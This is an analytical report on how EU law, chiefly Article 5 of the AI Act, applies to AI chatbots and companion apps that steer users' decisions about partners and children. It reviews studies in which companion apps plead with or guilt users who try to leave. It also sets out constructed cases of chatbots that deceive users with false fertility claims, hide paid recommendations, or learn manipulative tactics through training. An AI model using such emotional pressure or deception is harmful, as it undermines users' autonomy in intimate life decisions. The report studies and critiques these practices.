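# Do bans on manipulative AI cover systems that steer decisions about partners and children?

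## How AI systems can steer decisions about partners and children, and which laws apply

Several bodies of law limit how AI systems may influence their users. The best known is Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that manipulate people or exploit certain vulnerabilities in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Consumer law, data protection law and the rules for online platforms also cover some of this conduct. It is much less clear whether any of these rules covers a system that influences whom a user lives with or whether she has a child.

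Here, a "reproductive decision" means a decision about seeking, keeping or leaving a partner, or about having, delaying or not having a child. This is broader than the medical sense and includes breaking off an engagement. "Steering" means influence by an AI system that shifts a user's decision in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a chatbot steers a user if it talks him out of dating or rushes him into marriage.

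People encounter this influence in dating apps, general assistants such as ChatGPT, and AI companions. AI companions are chatbots designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. Character.AI and Replika are popular examples. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) report that companion use has risen sharply, particularly among young people.

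### How a system steers

The simplest way for an AI system to steer a decision is to choose which facts to give the user. Suppose a 34-year-old woman asks an assistant whether she can wait three years before trying for a child. An answer that covers only the decline of fertility with age pushes her to try sooner, while one that covers only careers, childcare costs and secondhand stories of women who conceived at 39 pushes her to wait, even though every sentence in both answers may be true.

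Framing changes how facts are worded without changing the facts. For example, a treatment that works for three patients in ten can be described as failing for seven in ten, and the same household can be called "childless" or "child-free."

Information and framing can shift a decision in one exchange with a stranger, but emotional pressure requires some attachment first, and companion apps have the means to build it. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) describes human-like cues that win trust, invitations to confide, and "emulated empathy", its term for a chatbot's performance of care. Attachment built this way can easily be used to apply pressure. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) places the grey area at the point where regular use turns into reliance, for instance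 when a bot shows distress as a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or pulls the child away from other people. Roeingh writes about children, but there is no obvious reason why the same mechanism would not work on adults.

Steering through repetition is harder to detect. In Roeingh's example, an AI companion brings up that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises always to be there, and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over weeks or months they may add up to a relationship that displaces human ones. With an adult, a companion might make forty mild remarks over half a year about how tiring dating is, and an assessor who read any one of those conversations would find nothing wrong with it.

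Memory lets an AI system target both pressure and repetition more precisely. If a user tells an AI companion about a miscarriage in March and asks in October whether to try again, the companion can bring up the miscarriage, which may sway her more than anything else it could say. The same memory also allows tact and sometimes makes users safer. Roeingh points out that a system with no record of a user's suicidal thoughts last night could miss vital context today. Teo and colleagues add that some vulnerabilities arise only through the conversations themselves, so a developer could not have listed them all in advance.

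A dating app can control whom a user meets without using words, by selecting which profiles appear, in what order and how often. Users cannot choose somebody the app never showed them, and will rarely know that the person was there. An operator could in principle favour matches that lead to marriage, or matches that fail and bring the customer back, and the user would see much the same screen either way.

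This can happen without anyone planning it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Teo and colleagues explain that human-like qualities often emerge without deliberate design and partly outside developers' control. Roeingh similarly says that chatbots' steady agreeableness can come from training.

Much steering is also just advice. If someone asks whether to freeze her eggs, a helpful answer will often influence her decision. Teo and colleagues make a similar point about AI companions, arguing that one without human warmth would be useless as a companion and that most documented interactions have been harmless. A ban on all steering would therefore be a bad law, and the EU has not passed one. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is narrower. It covers, among other things, manipulative techniques, which influence people by undermining their ability to decide freely rather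 than by giving them reasons or information. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, explains how the European Commission interprets this. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence, and they can count even when the person notices them but cannot resist. An emotional appeal that stays transparent and accurate is lawful persuasion.

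How far any of these methods moves real decisions is an empirical question, and a separate one from whether the law would object.

### Five constructed cases

The following cases are constructed. They describe no real company, clinic, government or campaign, and they keep their numbers throughout.

1. A company sells an AI companion by monthly subscription. When a subscriber mentions a date on Friday, the app replies in a wounded tone, brings up a rejection he once confided, and proposes an evening in with the companion instead.

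2. A user asks an assistant about having children later in life. The assistant recommends egg freezing at a named clinic because the clinic pays the assistant's provider for such recommendations, and nothing in the answer discloses the payment.

3. A government worried about its birth rate commissions a chatbot that gives free family advice. The contractor optimises the chatbot to raise births, keeping whatever style of conversation leads more users to have a child.

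4. A campaign group offers a free chatbot that uses false claims to change users' minds about having children. One version tells them that the contraceptive pill causes permanent infertility, so they had better start now; the other tells them that nearly every pregnancy after 35 ends in miscarriage, so they had better not try.

5. A general-purpose assistant leans one way whenever users ask whether to become parents. Nobody intended the lean or pays for it, and it shows only when somebody compares thousands of answers.

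Only case 4 covers steering in both directions, but the others could easily be reversed. A dating app could press a hesitant user to move in with someone. A clinic could pay for recommendations of sterilisation, and a government could want fewer births. Article 5 does not favour either direction, so the same tests apply to a reversed case, although the resulting harm may be different in kind.

The companion company and the clinic each have something to sell to the user, while the ministry and the campaign group do not. This matters because EU consumer law binds traders, who are people or bodies acting for purposes of their trade, business, craft or profession. The law protects transactional decisions, which are a consumer's decisions connected with a product, such as whether to buy, pay for, keep or cancel it, and do not include going on a date.

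### The instruments and their status

Two proposals from autumn 2026 have made it easy to confuse what the law requires with what the Commission wants it to require. The table separates existing requirements from proposed ones as of 5 December 2026.

| Instrument | What it does | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Bans harmful manipulation by AI systems, and harmful exploitation of vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | Law; applies since 2 February 2025 |
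| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires that users learn when they are interacting with an AI system | Law; applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Guidelines | Set out the Commission's reading of Article 5 | Published 4 February 2025; non-binding |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) | Forbids traders to mislead, pressure or otherwise treat consumers unfairly | Law since 2005, through national legislation |
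| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 25 | Forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces | Law |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Requires fair handling of personal data, including what users confide | Law |
| KIDS Act | Would protect minors online, with design duties for AI companions and chatbots | Proposed 17 September 2026; not law |
| Digital Fairness Act (DFA) | Would replace the UCPD and add rules on dark patterns and addictive design | Proposed 11 November 2026; not law |

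The dates for Article 5 come from *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which also describes the Guidelines as non-binding. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also explains that the Article 5 bans already apply, although the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus added two bans unrelated to steering, on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by an Irish law firm, says these apply from 2 December 2026.

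The KIDS Act would come closest to regulating companionship directly. According to Roeingh, its Article 14 would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also stop systems, by default, from reusing a minor's earlier conversations except where safety requires it. Both duties would apply only to companions and general chatbots that minors can access, so the Act would probably do little for an adult subscriber in case 1. The National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act* reports that the proposal is now with the European Parliament and the Council.

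The DFA would cover adults. It includes a general ban on dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their choices. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that users of habit-forming products must be able to switch off certain features, including simulated relationships that encourage continued use. This would be a modest remedy for somebody who is already attached. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) notes that the rules would not apply until twelve months after the regulation enters into force, and that negotiation is likely to change them.

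Article 5 does not mention partnership, pregnancy or parenthood. Negreiro and Anaç found in May 2026 that the EU had no specific law even for AI companions, and that few countries had proposed one. Their finding covers only companions, so it doesn't show whether a law elsewhere specifically names reproductive influence by AI. In the EU, an assessor who objects to one of the five cases has to rely on a rule about something else.

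### The order of questions

The fitting goes best in a fixed order: who acts, by what technique, on which decision, with what harm, and under which law.

The first step is to identify who is acting, because the AI Act's duties may not apply to them. The Act puts duties on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. People whose use is purely personal are exempt from the deployer's duties. A husband who has a chatbot draft messages pressing his wife for another child therefore does not breach those duties, but the company that made the chatbot still has its duties as a provider. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (the Guidelines in the table) make providers responsible for not marketing a system that is reasonably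 likely to behave in a prohibited way, and use a general-purpose chatbot as an example. They also call for safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate.

Next, the assessor identifies the steering technique and decides whether it went beyond persuasion. One transcript may be enough for case 4, where the claims are obviously false. The assessor needs months of messages for case 1 and a large sample of answers to different users for case 5.

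The type of decision matters because the laws protect different decisions. Article 5(1)(a) applies to any decision, provided there is material distortion, meaning that a person's behaviour changes substantially because their ability to make an informed decision has been appreciably impaired. The UCPD protects only transactional decisions. In case 1, a single message that sounds hurt may influence both whether the subscriber stays home on Friday and whether they renew their subscription.

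Both AI Act bans apply only to practices that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial harm, assessed by factors such as severity, cumulative effect and reversibility. The UCPD has no equivalent threshold, so it is enough that a practice is likely to sway an average consumer's transactional decision.

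It makes sense to pick the law only after identifying who acts, the technique, the decision and the harm, and more than one law may fit. The AI Act explicitly covers "manipulative" techniques and carries very large fines, but the European Commission says explicitly that a system that escapes Article 5 may still be unlawful under other EU law. In case 2, the actors are the assistant's provider and the clinic, which is a trader but probably neither provider nor deployer of the AI system. The technique is a concealed payment. The decision is both reproductive and transactional, because egg freezing is something the user buys. The harm may be no more than the price of a procedure she did not need, which might or might not be significant. An assessor who began with Article 5 could spend a long time on whether the harm is significant, although the UCPD, which does not depend on that question, was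 available from the start.

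## What studies show about companion apps and persuasive chatbots

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that measures whether an AI system changes an actual reproductive decision. Researchers have recorded how companion apps behave, tested which messages keep people chatting, followed chatbot users for a month, and measured how well chatbots argue about politics. An assessor has to argue from this related evidence, so it matters what each study measured and on whom.

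### What users meet in companion apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five apps that sell simulated relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They started with more than 130 apps and picked the most popular ones that focus on relationships and let users customise a character. One researcher followed a fixed script through each app in November 2025, creating an account and a character, trying the free features, then buying a subscription and cancelling it. Two researchers independently annotated what the app had shown from the free features onwards.

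They counted 276 dark patterns, using a definition that covers any interface that serves the designer at the user's expense, regardless of intent. Many were ordinary sales pressure, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X, or a "free" feature with limits in the small print. These may cost users money, but they have little to do with whether users go on dates.

The 171 instances of anthropomorphism, or design that presents software as human, are more relevant here. Characters professed a connection with the user very soon after the first messages, and some suggested going for a coffee or a walk together. Replika shows a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Three of the apps have levels that track the "relationship", and Paradot awards points for it.

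The researchers also told each app that they were about to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika and Linky asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character made a slightly guilt-inducing remark and walked away, while Paradot produced a portrait with a blank expression and no text. As Rauh and colleagues acknowledge, these are single messages and can't be used to estimate how often each app pleads with users to stay. Their walk-through covers only a new user's first sessions, so it cannot show the effects of memory and repetition over six months, and it did not measure effects on users.

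The annotators disagreed about 12% of the entries in the open-ended category, twice the average rate, often over when a common way of keeping users engaged becomes a dark pattern. Regulators applying a legal test for manipulation will probably have the same difficulty.

None of the categories covers what a character says about a user's human partner. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Sheds Light on AI Companions* is slightly more relevant. It summarises a study in which Replika's output encouraged several harmful behaviours, including "relational transgression", a broad term for violating the norms of a relationship. This is evidence that such output occurs, but it doesn't establish whether anyone left a partner because of it.

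### What happens when a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at a single moment, the goodbye, in far more detail. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the user's side of these conversations, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". The apps' replies were real, and each came after only four exchanges.

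Two coders sorted the replies by tactic. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics when users tried to leave.

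De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie sent a randomly assigned reply, either neutral or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these replies in an imagined exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply in this experiment was slightly cooler in tone than in the first.

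| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
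| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the neutral one, and because the researchers assigned them at random, the messages caused the difference. The message that hinted at something unsaid worked best, because it made people curious. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but were no more eager to quit. Some of the other messages worked partly by making people angry enough to write back, and enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of the messages.

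The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing, and found that about three quarters restated that they wanted to leave. Many kept writing out of politeness to the software, so staying longer did not mean that people had changed their minds.

In case 1, where the companion sounds hurt when a subscriber mentions a date, the nearest match is the pleading message. It had the smallest effect of the five, about 26 extra seconds, and put many readers off the app. On this evidence, the subscriber might well ignore the companion's reaction and go on his date. But the participants had no history with Jessie, while the subscriber has confided in his companion for months. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity message worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat. It did not test guilt, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open the possibility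 that guilt matters more in a long and intimate relationship.

The HBS AI Institute, announcing a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, adds that people who perceive manipulative intent become less likely to stay because they are curious. So some users can resist manipulation once they notice it.

### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

A chatbot might affect whether people find a partner without ever mentioning partners, if they spend enough time with it or become attached to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant trial. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

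The differences between these groups were small. With time spent held constant, people in the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those using text. For the engaging voice, the gap in dependence was 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal conversation left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but slightly less dependent. These results suggest that warmer and more intimate chatbots are not always more harmful.

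People who used the chatbot more each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less with other people. This result best fits the worry, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Chatting may have displaced human company, or people whose social lives were getting worse may have chatted more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), an accompanying paper, lists the team's preregistered questions, which compare voice with text and one type of conversation with another.

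The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all conditions, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain this. Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and 71.5% had never used a companion app, so they were not typical of people who consider themselves in a relationship with one. More than half were married or in a relationship, but the four main outcomes did not include changes in those relationships.

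Other studies found benefits, or no clear link between use and loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who chatted daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days less lonely than the control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because a daily check-in from researchers can feel caring. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active companion users, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but the survey doesn't show whether they withdrew from people or had few people to begin with.

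### How well chatbots persuade

The strongest evidence on whether chatbots can change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

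Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. In the third experiment, professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points. Eight hours of coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' performance.

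The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its writing. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54, and it made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is mostly persuasion by information, which is quite different from the pleading messages of a companion app, so an assessor should not treat the two as evidence of the same technique.

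Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants could barely tell when their conversation partner was making things up. This is probably the most useful finding in the literature for case 4, the campaign chatbot that makes false claims about the pill and miscarriage. A user who hears thirty confident statements about fertility has little chance of picking out the invented ones.

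Persuading someone to change a policy opinion or give away £1 is still very different from persuading them to marry or have a child. Giving away a pound received minutes earlier costs almost nothing and needs nobody else's agreement. Marriage requires another person's consent and usually follows months of thought, in which friends, parents and the partner all have a say. People also know far more about their own relationships than about most policies, which may protect them somewhat, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew the issue well (5.4 points against 7.0).

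When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The team also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the donation experiment. So a single conversation in March would probably have little effect on a decision a couple makes in December.

Even so, effects on reproductive decisions are not necessarily weaker. A companion talks to its user every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested strangers, and they point out that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. Some reproductive decisions, such as cancelling a first date, take seconds and are more like making a small donation than getting married. A couple can also put off having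 a child many times without ever deciding against it, so a small push to wait could matter if it came often enough.

### Evidence on dating, marriage and children

The studies that do cover human relationships are mostly surveys and interviews. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, a review, describes research on romantic chatbots as at an early stage and reliant on observational data. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of social chatbots more broadly, describes large-scale and longer-term evidence as rare.

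The most detailed account of how AI companions affect users' love lives is *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults who were dating one. Participants said that they felt better, had learned new social skills, and had come to expect more of future partners. They also said they had the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. But they described the relationship as a drug they couldn't quit, and said it had left them less interested in romance with people.

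Both changes could delay a partnership, yet most people would welcome the first and worry about the second. An assessor who knew only that a user had stopped dating could not tell which had happened. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot establish that the companion caused either change, but it shows that the same product can plausibly push people in opposite directions. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) reach a compatible view from relationship science in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection*, arguing that chatbots can respond in ways people experience as supportive, which creates opportunities for growth.

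Surveys show that many people have used AI romantic companions, including people who already have partners. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, 19% of US adults have chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. *Secret Soulmates*, from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, reports that 15% of young adults who are dating, engaged or married regularly use one. The Institute for Family Studies' article *Simulated Soulmates* suggests that young people in committed relationships may be at least as likely to use romantic companions as single people are.

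The Wheatley Institute warns that partnered people's use of companion apps may affect the stability of their real relationships. That is possible, but the share of partnered people who use the apps can't show it. Someone in an unhappy marriage has more reason to look for comfort in an app, and the marriage might have ended anyway. Similarly, the link that the Institute for Family Studies reports between companion apps and depression could arise because depressed people have more reason to use the apps.

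Tremayne-Pengelly's *MIT Study Finds Chatbot Love Is Real* describes an analysis of online posts which found that relationships with chatbots often begin unintentionally. Surveys of people who sign up for companion apps could miss users who did not set out to find a companion.

PsyPost's *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners* describes a survey in one country about romance with virtual agents and the intention to marry. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether virtual romance changes people's interest in marriage or whether people with little interest in marriage are drawn to virtual romance. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* covers a small and mostly male sample of users who role-play marriage and parenthood with a chatbot. It does not show how this role-play affects family formation, because a virtual baby may replace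 a real one, serve as practice for having one, or have no bearing on whether users have one.

Fertility researchers have only begun to take an interest in AI relationships. EMJ, a medical publisher, cites a 2026 contribution by Grace and colleagues on AI relationships and fertility intentions, in a supplement of the journal *Human Reproduction*. Even a strong result would be about intentions, and people often have more or fewer children than they intended.

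### What an assessor may infer

An assessor in case 1 can treat the technique as documented. Popular companion apps have sent pleading messages to users who wanted to leave, some within minutes of first use. Experimental evidence shows that these messages prolong a conversation. It is a reasonable guess that they would keep a man at home on a Friday night, but it is conjecture that they would keep him single for years. Both audits tested apps in 2025, and these apps change constantly, so the audits show what such products can do but cannot replace evidence about the particular app.

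There is better evidence that the campaign group's chatbot in case 4 could influence people, because the persuasion experiments did change opinions. Beliefs about contraception can probably be changed too. Nobody seems to have tested whether a woman would stop taking the pill after such a conversation, but the step from belief to action is short here, and an unplanned pregnancy could follow long before the false belief had faded.

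Case 2 involves paid recommendations, case 3 a chatbot optimised for births, and case 5 an unintended lean. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots persuaded people to make purchases. That work is some evidence in the case of the clinic's egg freezing, although egg freezing is more expensive and serious than an ordinary purchase. For the ministry's chatbot, an assessor would have to extrapolate from effects on opinions to effects on births. For the assistant in case 5, an assessor would need separate evidence of the lean itself, because a system's ability to persuade when researchers instruct it to is weak evidence of which way it leans when a user simply asks for advice.

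Researchers have mostly studied whether companion apps draw people away from human relationships, and have done little work on whether an AI system can hurry someone into a marriage or a pregnancy. Nothing in the persuasion experiments suggests that this would be harder to do.

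## Testing for a prohibited manipulative technique

De Freitas and colleagues found that pleading messages can keep people in a chat for longer, but that does not make the messages unlawful. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if they meet three further conditions. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

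The fullest official reading of these words is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission calls for a narrow interpretation because the Article 5 bans interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines (paragraph 57). It also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm (paragraph 61). The Future of Privacy Forum treats this link as a fifth condition in addition to the Commission's four, and concludes that the threshold is high and in places very subjective.

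According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques intended to change behaviour. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers unintended effects. Without these changes, the article would probably miss most steering by chatbots, because it happens in messages that users can read.

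### Three kinds of technique

The European Commission states in paragraph 63 that a system needs to use only one of the three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work without the person's awareness. The examples in paragraph 65 include images that flash by too quickly to notice and speech hidden under other sounds. A dating app that flashed pictures of newborns between profiles, for a few hundredths of a second each, would be using a subliminal technique. An app that put a large photograph of a happy family on its payment page would not, because users can see the photograph and discount it.

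It is less clear whether ranking profiles counts as a subliminal technique. Paragraph 65 also lists "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. A dating app does something similar if it puts everyone who wants children far down the list for a user who wants them too. But most of the European Commission's examples are stimuli that people don't consciously perceive, and any app with more profiles than a user can view has to put them in some order. On a narrow reading, hidden ranking alone is probably not subliminal.

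Purposefully manipulative techniques are the most relevant to AI companions. The European Commission defines them as techniques designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy (paragraph 67). One of its examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages (paragraph 68). Suppose a woman has told her AI companion that her father left the family when she was nine. A companion that brings him up whenever she mentions moving in with her boyfriend would meet this element. An assistant that gives her reasons to wait when she asks for them would not, even if some of the reasons upset her.

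Deceptive techniques, which the European Commission covers in paragraphs 70 to 73, involve presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The campaign chatbot in case 4, which tells users that the pill causes permanent infertility, is an example. However, a chatbot that incidentally makes things up may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users about this and built in safeguards. So a general assistant that once invents the average length of an engagement would not meet this element of the ban.

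An invented miscarriage rate is harder to excuse. The European Commission does not extend this leniency to systems meant for, or deployed in, sensitive contexts where serious consequences are likely, and it gives health as an example. A fertility clinic's chatbot clearly works in such a context. It is unclear whether a general assistant does when someone happens to ask it about fertility.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine only partly protects them from deception. In paragraph 71, the European Commission says such notices can reduce the risk, but a footnote to the next paragraph warns that deceptive techniques may still have significant effects despite them. For example, a user who knows that her companion is software can still believe what it tells her about her boyfriend.

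### Where persuasion ends

Article 5(1)(a) does not prohibit lawful persuasion, including emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. In paragraph 128, the European Commission describes persuasion as helping people weigh information for themselves, and manipulation as usually covert. A chatbot may therefore tell a hesitant couple that many parents describe their children as the great joy of their lives, if that is accurate, but it may not hide its purpose and exploit the wife's fear that her husband will leave her.

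In paragraph 129, the Commission offers a further test based on who benefits. Manipulation often benefits the manipulator and harms the other person, while persuasion benefits both. This test is a poor guide to decisions about partners and children. Nobody can know beforehand whether a man would be better off going on a particular date, and a pregnancy that a chatbot talked a woman into may turn out to be very good for her. An assessor can at least find out who profits, but profit doesn't prove manipulation, since honest advisers also make money.

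Consent is more useful. In paragraph 130, the European Commission gives the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language, which is not manipulation if users know about the techniques and have freely agreed to them. By the same reasoning, a shy user could ask an app to nag him until he answers his matches, but he would not have agreed to pressure about whom to marry. Paragraph 132 similarly allows medical treatment, so a therapist could use an AI system to treat a patient's severe fear of childbirth if the patient explicitly consents and the treatment meets medical standards.

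Advertising is not manipulative in itself either, according to paragraph 133. A clinic may use AI to show advertisements for egg freezing to women in their thirties. An assistant that presents a paid recommendation as neutral advice, as in case 2, is harder to defend as persuasion, because the user cannot take the payment into account.

Some influence fits neither the description of persuasion nor that of manipulation. In paragraph 128, the European Commission expects persuasion to include an explanation of the system's objectives and functioning, and few chatbots give one each time they offer an opinion. A chatbot that omits the explanation is not necessarily manipulating anyone, because the article requires a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and a missing explanation is at most evidence of one.

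### Systems that learn to manipulate

The European Commission says in paragraph 69 that the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques also covers techniques that nobody intended the system to use. A system may learn these from training data that contains many instances of manipulation. It may also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly and can therefore reward manipulating the raters. The Commission takes the same view of learned deception in paragraph 73. In paragraph 82, it accepts that a system may have its own objective of distorting behaviour, even if neither the provider nor the deployer shares it.

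Manipulative behaviour is exempt if it is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental". A workable test would treat behaviour as more than incidental if it persists because it helps the system do what its training rewards.

In case 3, if frightening people about a lonely old age raises births, a chatbot optimised for births will end up frightening people. The government's contractor could hardly call this incidental, even if nobody there had ever read a conversation. The assistant in case 5 also leans one way on parenthood, but as far as anyone knows nothing rewarded the lean, so the exception suits it much better. (A lean may not be a manipulative technique in the first place.)

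The exception depends on both how the behaviour arose and what the provider did. A company that never checked how its AI companion talks about users' dates would struggle to show that it took appropriate measures. An assessor should ask what the company tested for, what it found, and what it changed as a result.

### Distorting a decision

Even an openly manipulative technique is lawful under Article 5(1)(a) if it does not distort anyone's behaviour enough. For each remaining element except harm, the table gives one example that meets it and one that does not.

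| Element | Paragraphs of the Guidelines | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective or effect | 76, 82–84 | A dating company tests which guilt-inducing notifications make users drop a promising conversation, and keeps those that work | A dating app tells a user that a match has replied |
| Material distortion | 76–78 | After weeks of reproaches from her companion, a woman breaks off her engagement | A man types for one more minute, then leaves for his date |
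| Impaired informed decision | 78–79 | A couple stops using contraception because a chatbot has told them, falsely, that they are infertile | A couple with accurate fertility figures hears a blunt opinion that they should start soon |
| Decision not otherwise taken | 60, 77, 84 | A woman cancels a date she was looking forward to, minutes after a chatbot invents a criminal record for the man | A man who has already left his wife asks a chatbot to help him word a letter to her |

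The European Commission notes in paragraph 82 that a system's objective can differ from the purpose for which the company offers it. A company may describe its app as a friendly companion in the app store but design it to stop people from leaving. Companies rarely advertise such an objective, so the best evidence of it would be internal documents and test results.

If nobody had the objective, an assessor has to rely on the effect. The European Commission explains in paragraph 84 that the effect need not have fully materialised, but there must be sufficient indication that it is likely, based on scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's influence in real life. Published experiments therefore count as evidence, although an assessor still has to connect them to the product.

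The European Commission's reading is somewhat looser than the article, which describes a technique "causing them to take a decision" and so seems to require that somebody has actually taken one. The Commission bases its reading on consumer law, where a likely effect is enough. A company in court would surely insist on the literal wording and cite the Commission's own call for a narrow interpretation. But the article also bans placing a system on the market, which happens before any customer has used it, so it would make little sense for the ban to apply only after someone had made a bad decision.

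In paragraph 76, the European Commission contrasts material distortion with a minor influence. That distinction excludes much of what companion apps do from the prohibition. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, for example, pleading gained 26 extra seconds, which is too little time for anyone to lose a partner.

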